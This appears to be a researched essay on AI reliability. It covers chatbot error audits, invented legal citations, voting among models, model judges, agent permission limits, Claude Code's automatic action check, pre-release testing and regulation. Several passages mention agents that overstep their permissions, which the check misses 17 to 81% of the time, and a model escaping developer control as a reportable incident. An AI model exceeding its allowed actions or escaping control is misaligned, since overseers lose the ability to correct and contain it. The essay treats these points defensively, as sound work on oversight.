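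### Are people better off without a chatbot?

An error rate is hard to interpret unless we know what people would have done without the chatbot. A voter who doesn't ask one may read an outdated leaflet, ask a neighbour or not vote. None of the four audits measured how often people find the right answer without a chatbot. Which?, a British consumer organisation, did compare five free chatbots with its own journalists on money questions, but most people can't consult a financial journalist.

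MIT Sloan describes a study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who collected questions that real people would ask about their finances. They put the questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people with different incomes, savings and jobs, then turned the replies into financial decisions from age 22 to 90, with random setbacks. The resulting decisions were closer than real behaviour to what standard economic models recommend, such as saving more while working.

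This doesn't necessarily conflict with Saturn's results, because the two tests measure different things. An answer can fail Saturn's test by leaving out one allowance and still give someone with no savings a good reason to start saving. However, the simulation assumes that people follow the advice, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that. The simulation also treats the economic models as the right standard, which not everyone would accept.

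A study of real patients also found evidence of benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool. The study found no clear difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research.

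The Kenyan tool avoided some of the difficulties seen in the Oxford trial. Clinicians didn't have to think of a question or decide when to ask it, because the tool worked from notes they were already writing. They also had the training to judge its warnings. The two studies suggest that whether a model helps depends heavily on who uses it and how it fits into their work, so neither result should be applied to the other setting.

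### Invented citations in court

A well-known early case outside an experiment is Mata v. Avianca, in which two New York lawyers filed a document in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT in the same conversation whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Looking up the citations in a legal database would have exposed the error. A judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

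The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025. Most involve false citations, but some involve false quotations or arguments. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves.

Nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI, so the total doesn't give a failure rate. If 700 false filings came from 10,000 such documents, the rate would be 7%, but if they came from a million, it would be 0.07%. The count also misses invented citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew in time, or that the judge didn't mention in a written decision.

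Growth in the database also does not show that models are getting worse. If the number of documents written with AI rose tenfold while the share with invented citations fell by half, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. Opposing lawyers and judges have also learned to look for false citations, and more of them now know where to report them.

Surveys that ask whether an error has ever happened have a similar problem. Randall mentions a warning from the software company Macabacus that most finance firms have sent a client an error produced by AI. A firm that sends thousands of documents a year would count as one of them after a single mistake, and nearly every firm would presumably say yes if asked the same question about human errors.

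Still, the court cases are good evidence that people fail to check answers properly even when they have strong reasons to. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, their opponents have an incentive to find mistakes, and a short search usually turns up the correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit claim or a rash has none of these protections.

### The Mount Shasta rescue

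A false citation is unusually easy to trace because the document contains the error, but the cause of an accident is much harder to establish. A 2026 rescue on Mount Shasta, a volcano in northern California, drew attention because a chatbot may have contributed to the incident, though how much it contributed is uncertain.

Rescuers also help people who planned their trips with a map, a website or a friend's advice. To blame a chatbot, an investigator would need the full conversation, including what the users said about their experience and equipment and any warnings the chatbot gave. The investigator would also need evidence that the users would have chosen differently without the chatbot's advice. A person who has already decided to climb may ask questions until a reply supports the plan. Even if that reply is wrong and the person follows it, it may not have changed the outcome.

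## Can a dependable system be built from an unreliable model?

Since people often miss a model's mistakes, the system around the model has to catch them or limit the damage. Engineers in other fields have long built dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. Many servers, for example, store extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a flipped bit in memory. A database saves its earlier state so it can undo an update that fails halfway.

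Similar methods can work with language models under certain conditions. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Checking answers helps if the checker is more reliable at recognising wrong answers than the model is at avoiding them. Restricting an agent helps if someone can prevent or undo its most harmful actions.

### When a vote helps

Suppose three models each have a 90% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each model has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, because voting favours the more likely answer even when it is wrong.

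Majority voting doesn't improve accuracy if the models always fail on the same questions, because the majority is then right 90% of the time, like each model alone. Partly shared mistakes also reduce the benefit substantially. If all three models fail on the same 5% of questions and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Adding more models that fail on those same questions can't raise this above 95%.

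Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose ten models each have a 40% chance of solving a maths problem, and no two give the same wrong answer. The right answer wins if at least two models find it, which happens 95% of the time.

### How often models share mistakes

Software engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

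In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

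Many of the programs had the same geometric mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million across all possible groups of three programs. But one bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

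In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 medium-difficulty programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed, where a backup would be most useful.

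Models share factual mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question with three wrong options wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

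A vote can also do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The models averaged only about 75%, so voting would help someone who didn't know which model was best, though the researchers conclude that it does not help.

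Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports better results. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each question, and Liu compared three ways of choosing among them: taking the most common answer, having a model score the answers, and taking the answer that a panel of four different models most often reached independently. The last column shows how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Most common answer (% right) | Scored by a model (% right) | Panel's choice (% right) | Panel united on a wrong answer (%) |
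|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 14.3 |

The panel helped most on competition maths, where wrong answers can be almost any number. It helped much less on the two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 20-point gain there amounts to six questions. The MMLU-Pro scores were far below the 68 to 82% that other models scored in the padding experiment described earlier, so something in the set-up may have held these models back.

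### A million steps without an error

Voting among repeated answers from a single model can work very well when the model's mistakes are random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method with GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had failed at around eight disks.

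The researchers made a separate request for each move, giving the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. Their software discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. It kept asking until one move was three votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same move, the chance that the right move wins by k votes is

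1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting.

Voting worked because the model rarely got the same step wrong twice. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps with one right answer each. Few office jobs can be divided this way, and if the model had consistently misapplied the strategy, voting would have selected the wrong move.

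### Checks outside the model

An unreliable model can be very useful if there is a dependable way to check its output. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If a model finds a valid proof in only 5% of its attempts, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the proof assistant rejects the invalid ones. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

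Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only some inputs. All 48 programs in the missile experiment passed 200 tests, but 21 of them later failed. A small weakness in a check matters a lot when most attempts are wrong. Suppose 5% of the programs a model writes are correct, and all of these pass the tests, along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 correct programs and about 48 wrong ones pass, so nearly half of the programs that pass are faulty. If only 0.1% of the wrong programs pass, about 2% of those that pass are faulty.

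Open-ended advice has no comparable check. If a tenant asks whether to withhold rent, the right answer may depend on the lease, local law and how the landlord is likely to react, and the tenant may not discover a mistake for months. Software can check parts of the answer, such as whether a cited law exists. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. A database would expose the invented ones, but it wouldn't show that a real law doesn't apply to the case.

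### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge another's open-ended answers. In a factual recall test described in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts matched human annotators' on 90 to 93% of answers.

Judges do worse when the verdict is partly a matter of taste. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of which of two answers is better. On a benchmark of human preferences, the better judges agreed with people about 85% of the time. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

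kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These judges scored only about 0.5. Ties, which the 85% figure leaves out, probably account for some of the drop. On a benchmark with objectively right answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.28.

Consistent verdicts can still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, but both tended to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Developers can catch this by showing the model each pair of answers in both orders.

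Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on five small models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their combined vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three equally accurate independent judges.

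The judge may also share the mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when a specialised judging model was confidently wrong, three general language models gave the same verdict 96 to 97% of the time. Some of these cases may be errors in the reference labels, but a developer who has only the models' verdicts can't tell which. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

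Model judges are therefore most useful for sorting large numbers of answers, with people checking a random sample of their verdicts, including cases where every judge agreed.

### Limiting the damage

When nobody can catch every mistake, designers can limit the damage a mistake does. Pan and colleagues recommend instructing an agent as carefully as one would instruct a junior employee, while giving it only the access an untrusted program would get. A separate system that the agent can't switch off should check each action against a list of permitted tools and targets. For example, an agent that sorts invoices might be able to read them and suggest a payment, but not send money.

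Reversible actions are safer, but giving an agent permission to act doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo the result. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drafted ratings of how reversible the actions of 536 agent tools are. The tools' labels disagreed with the draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools, and one AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases. Even specialists may therefore find it hard to say in advance what an agent can undo. In the paper's experiments, recovery depended on what the system had saved and what had changed since. For instance, restoring yesterday's copy of a file also removes any edits a colleague made this morning.

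Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse earlier actions or decisions. Ways to undo effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

Trying again can also do harm. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. If the payment went through, a second attempt pays twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did nothing, or if repeating the action has no further effect. One solution is to give every payment a unique number so the bank can ignore duplicates.

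Gradual release limits how many people a new fault affects. If an agent makes one wrong payment per 10,000 requests and the service handles a million requests a day, a full release causes about 100 wrong payments a day. Releasing it to 1% of requests causes about one a day, though staff may need several days to notice the fault.

Monitoring also requires a record of how much people use the system. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 events in which companies' self-driving test cars left autonomous mode in California. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for months with unusually many or few events.

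### Asking a person to confirm

Asking for confirmation before a risky step works only if people read the request. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users stopped paying close attention and clicked "approve". The company's alternative is an automatic check on each action, which it extended to most subscribers in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

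Hyrax reports the tests behind this decision, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People might be more careful with their own files, but the decline over a session suggests that frequent requests wear down attention. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of proposed plans, so asking once about the whole plan may get more careful attention.

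The automatic check also makes mistakes. According to Resilient Cyber, earlier figures from Anthropic showed that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a check with these error rates would let through 17 dangerous commands in a million and block about 4,000 harmless ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the check missed 81% of risky actions.

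Human checking also takes time. If a task takes d minutes by hand, checking the agent's work takes v minutes, and the agent is right with probability p, the average time with the agent is

v + (1 − p) × d

This assumes that the check finds every error and that the person then does the task from scratch. If a task takes ten minutes and the agent is right 90% of the time, a two-minute check cuts the person's average time to three minutes. If the check takes nine minutes or more, the agent saves no time. The journalists who sometimes needed hours to verify a single news answer might have been quicker researching it themselves.

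Reviewers can save time by checking only the cases on which several models disagree. With three independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three agree in 73% of cases, and the shared answer is wrong in 0.14% of those. If the models all fail on the same 5% of questions, as in the earlier example, 5.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, and nobody reviews those errors.

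### Testing before release

A company that wants to let an agent work unchecked needs evidence that serious failures are rare. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure. The table shows roughly how many trials are needed for different numbers of failures.

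| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

By this measure, the 200 tests in the missile experiment could support only the claim that a program's failure rate was below about 1.5%. The worst program failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

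The trials also need to cover many different tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on one customer request in 1,000 and handles the rest perfectly. Running 30 requests 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but only a 3% chance of including a request that fails. Testing 3,000 different requests once each gives a 95% chance. A good test uses many different requests and also repeats them, to find those on which the agent succeeds only sometimes.

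The company also needs a way to recognise failures. If it uses a model as the judge and that model misses half of them at random, the company needs 6,000 trials with no detected failures instead of 3,000. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent, running more trials won't reveal them.

Testers can find problems sooner by putting a system under unusual stress. Engineers often do this with parts, and Pan and colleagues suggest doing it with agents by adding faulty data, broken tools or heavier use. For a refund agent, testers could add typos, split a request over several messages or make the database time out. They can learn what to fix from these failures, but not how often the agent will fail in normal use. To estimate that rate, they need a random sample of realistic requests.

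Before the test, the company should decide which failures are minor, costly or unacceptable, and set a limit for each based on how the system will be used. If a wrong refund costs $80 on average and a human check costs $2, skipping the check saves money when fewer than 2.5% of refunds are wrong, assuming the check would catch them all. This calculation doesn't suit severe failures such as deleting customer records. Showing that such a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 trials without one, so removing the agent's access is usually cheaper as well as safer.

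Whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts.

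## Why does reliability deserve public attention apart from attacks?

A company can test an agent thoroughly and limit its permissions, but the people whom the agent's mistakes would harm usually can't find out whether the company has done so. Some of them never chose the system or don't know they are dealing with one. That is a reason to treat reliability as a public concern even when nobody is attacking the system.

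### The assumption that AI works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI policy often skip the basic question of whether the product works. People who worry about misuse assume that a criminal would get a capable tool, and those who want to make an algorithm fairer often assume that its predictions are useful. The researchers cite a review that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised.

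"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself reportedly caused harm, selected from a database of more than 800 cases. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had design flaws, failed in real use, or couldn't do what the seller had promised. In Michigan, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

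These cases show that faulty systems reached the market and did serious harm. The researchers selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how common such systems were. All the cases also predate ChatGPT.

The argument fits current language models less well. Raji and colleagues contrast a product that works, whose benefits and drawbacks people can weigh, with one that doesn't work and so has no place on the market. A chatbot that answers most election questions correctly but gets some deadlines wrong fits neither category. The researchers also called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI extremely premature, since such a system would first have to work. Models have since become far more capable but still make basic mistakes, so governments may have to deal with both unreliability and the risk of losing control. The researchers' practical advice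 is still useful. They recommend asking for evidence that a system does its job before debating how to use it.

Official reports make part of this argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the researchers' classification of failures, and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has a section on reliability that mostly leaves attacks to other sections. It concludes that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses. The report supports the claim that the problem is real, but makes no policy recommendations.

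### Frequent errors and shared faults

Ordinary errors can happen whenever people use a system, even if no one has a motive to attack it. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them asked one important question a week and 1% of the answers were wrong, that would be 7 million wrong answers a week. Even if only one in a thousand of those did any harm, 7,000 people would be harmed each week.

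The last step in this calculation, from wrong answers to harm, is the weakest. Audits estimate how often answers are wrong, but hardly any research follows people afterwards to see how the wrong answers affected them. Bengio and colleagues list medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal documents and financial losses among the documented harms, but don't estimate how common they are. We can therefore be confident that errors are frequent, but much less certain that they often cause serious harm.

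Errors by people working separately are also less likely to happen all at once than errors by one widely used model. Suppose staff at 1,000 benefit offices interpret a new rule separately, and each office has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten offices will get it wrong, and there will almost never be more than 25. If all the offices instead rely on one model with a 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every office gets it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. Using several companies' models would help less than it seems, because they share many of their mistakes.

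The developer can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, which might be faster than retraining the staff of ten offices. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and if every office gives the same wrong answer, a claimant who asks for a second opinion will hear it again.

### Who pays for the mistakes

An error in a chatbot's tax advice may do more damage to someone who uses the chatbot because they can't afford an accountant than to a wealthy person, who can have an accountant check the advice.

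Some evidence suggests that people with fewer resources also get more errors. Raji and colleagues cite face recognition that failed more often on women with darker skin, and a hospital algorithm whose errors mainly affected Black and lower-income patients. Those were older systems, not language models. The chatbot audits described earlier found that answers were less complete in Spanish than in English, and that free models failed more often on financial questions than paid ones. None of this research measured the resulting losses. It also doesn't consider that people who can't pay for professional advice may gain the most from a chatbot that is usually right.

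The work of checking a model's output can also fall on people who had no say in using the model. Suppose a company sends 10,000 customers a notice written by AI, skipping the hour an employee would need to check it carefully. If each customer spends three minutes making sure the notice is correct, together they spend 500 hours. Courts have a similar problem with invented citations, which opposing lawyers and judges have to look up. Nobody seems to have measured how much checking companies pass on to others.

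### Do markets already reward reliability?

Companies have good reason to make products that work, because customers leave if they don't. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, it acknowledged that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works" (quoted in Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Commission still wanted legal requirements to make the worst operators improve.

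Recent experience partly supports the objection. According to Bengio and colleagues, greater reliability has led to much wider commercial use, so developers profit from reliability. Anthropic also restored Claude Code's higher reasoning effort after users complained, as a company in a working market should.

Customers can reward reliability only if they can see it. Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success, and few buyers have time to run each task repeatedly to check. Even large buyers can miss important details. Raji and colleagues describe how Amazon sold police departments face recognition software with a default confidence threshold of 80%. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the software at that setting, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95%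 or 99%, but that advice was hard to find in the manuals, and at least one police customer said it hadn't known about it.

Buyers may also know about a problem and go ahead anyway. New York's transport authority continued with a face recognition programme after a pilot had a reported error rate of 100%. In Michigan, the fraud algorithm chosen by the state harmed the people accused of fraud. Market pressure is weakest in cases like these because the people harmed are not the customers.

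### When the service stops

An office that starts using a model can still do the work by hand if the service fails. Some years later, the people who knew how may have left without anyone training their replacements. A short outage that once would only have slowed the work could then stop it.

Suppose an office handles 400 claims a day with a model and could handle 100 without it. A one-day outage leaves 300 claims undone. If staff can then process 40 extra claims a day, catching up takes seven and a half days. If nobody can work without the model, all 400 are left and it takes ten. A week-long outage would create a backlog that takes months to clear.

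AI services can go down without being attacked. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. An office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both at once. A service can also fail while it appears to be running, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when it returned malformed content in August 2026.

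It is less clear how much people already depend on AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in the United States in November and December 2025, and weighted the results to represent the population aged 16 and over. Roughly a quarter said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable. This included about a fifth of the 56% who worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI, and about a third of the other 44%.

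These answers come from individuals imagining an outage, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or government offices. The claim that institutions are losing the ability to work without AI is plausible but mostly a forecast. It is still worth acting on early, because keeping a few people in practice is much easier than rebuilding a lost skill.

### What users and the public worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* provides evidence of public concern. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted their answers into categories, and one person could raise several concerns.

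Unreliability came first, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Malicious use, which includes hacking, scams and weapons, came to 13.0%, and the risk of human extinction or loss of control to 6.7%.

The ranking of concerns depends partly on how Anthropic drew the categories. Misinformation, which includes deepfakes and propaganda, was counted separately from malicious use and had 13.6%. If nobody had raised both, the two combined would have had 26.6%, almost the same as unreliability. The most common concern also isn't necessarily the strongest. Many people raised unreliability alongside something else, and worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

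In Anthropic's interviews with AI users, 37% discussed how unreliability hinders good decisions, and about four fifths of those had experienced the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had experienced it firsthand. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time with AI, but just under a fifth mentioned time savings that proved illusory, in part because the output had to be checked. One American called this checking a permanent "fact-check tax".

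Everyone in this group used Claude and chose to give an interview, so they don't represent the public. When Anthropic surveyed a representative sample of Americans about 20 possible harms, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about mental dependence and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries, and Anthropic doesn't mention unreliability among them. People who rarely use AI may have seen few of the mistakes that regular users often run into.

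Respondents to the American survey chose the three measures they thought most likely to make AI benefit humanity. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm was the most common choice, picked by 47%. Only 15% trusted the companies to decide how to develop and use AI. These results show what people want done, but neither survey shows how large any risk is.

### Rare catastrophes, human mistakes and security

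Deliberate misuse could do far more harm in one event than thousands of ordinary errors. Suppose errors cost a million people $100 each in a year, or $100 million in total. An attack that would do $100 billion of damage has the same expected cost if its chance that year is 0.1%, and ten times that cost if its chance is 1%. Nobody knows the real probability well, and a dollar figure leaves out deaths and irreversible damage.

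This is a good reason to spend more on preventing the worst kinds of misuse, but a weaker reason to neglect ordinary errors, because each extra hour or dollar should go where it prevents the most harm. Testing a benefits chatbot with misspelled questions costs little money, and the staff who would do it are rarely the people who could stop a biological attack.

People make mistakes too, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from a model that replaces a tired clerk or an outdated leaflet. Bengio and colleagues accept this but argue that AI failures raise distinct concerns because they are new, hard to predict and may happen on a large scale, and because users tend to trust answers that sound confident. The novelty will fade as people gain experience. The other concerns are better supported, though they don't show that a given model is worse than the person it replaces. The clinics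 in Kenya made fewer errors with AI support, so barring such tools until they were nearly perfect could harm patients.

Work on security may also make systems more reliable. Bengio and colleagues recommend adversarial training, which exposes a model to difficult inputs, as one way to reduce ordinary failures. Limiting an agent's permissions helps whether it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers accidental and deliberate causes together.

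Better defences against attacks would fix only some reliability problems. They wouldn't correct an outdated voting deadline, make a model repeat its successes or stop a company from sending requests to the wrong server, so someone still has to look for those problems separately.

### What the EU's rules cover

The EU's AI Act addresses accidents and attacks separately. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup plans. A separate paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses.

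High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and tools that pose a significant risk to people in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A general chatbot that someone asks about tax is normally not high-risk, but a tool for choosing job applicants that a company builds on the same model may be.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models focus more on attacks. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must ensure adequate cybersecurity and test the models against simulated attacks. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make them robust to noisy or unfamiliar data. The Act doesn't explain this omission, but they suggest it may result from complicated negotiations, since the first draft didn't cover general-purpose models at all.

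Even the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Technical standards were late, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| System | Accuracy and robustness duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
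| Older high-risk systems, if their design later changes significantly | The date of the change, once the rules above apply |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private company could therefore put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting these duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

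The rules also do little to help buyers compare reliability. Developers have to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't explicitly require them to publish how consistent the system is or how much its accuracy drops under difficult conditions. The Commission has to encourage better ways of measuring robustness, which could eventually fill this gap.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

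A person who has already lost money needs compensation more than a technical standard. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot suggested that travellers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline didn't allow this and refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", according to Mondaq, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments in February 2024. The tribunal found that the airline owed users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

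Business Law Today reports that the tribunal also held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. This makes the company responsible for checking, and it can correct a wrong answer once for everybody.

The case is a limited precedent. The tribunal isn't a court, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that its decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The airline's duty of care arose from its commercial relationship with Moffatt. If Moffatt had gotten the false fare information from ChatGPT instead, a claim against OpenAI would have raised different questions.

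Raji and colleagues see several existing US laws that could apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Goods normally come with an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Product liability was less promising when they wrote in 2022, because defective software had never led to a verdict under it and courts tended to treat purely financial losses as a matter for contract law.

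Liability also works poorly when each person's loss is small. If a chatbot's outdated tax advice costs two million people $100 each, the total loss is $200 million, but few would sue over $100. Many would never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

### Failures that nobody has to report

Regulators could find such patterns if companies had to report them, but reporting rules focus on severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. MultiState (2025) describes the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts only narrow kinds of event. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

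California's SB-53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists these as harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The $200 million loss from bad tax advice would fall below the law's damage threshold, and it probably isn't the kind of event the law covers anyway.

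The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) shows that the harm can be indirect. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the developer may have to report the incident.

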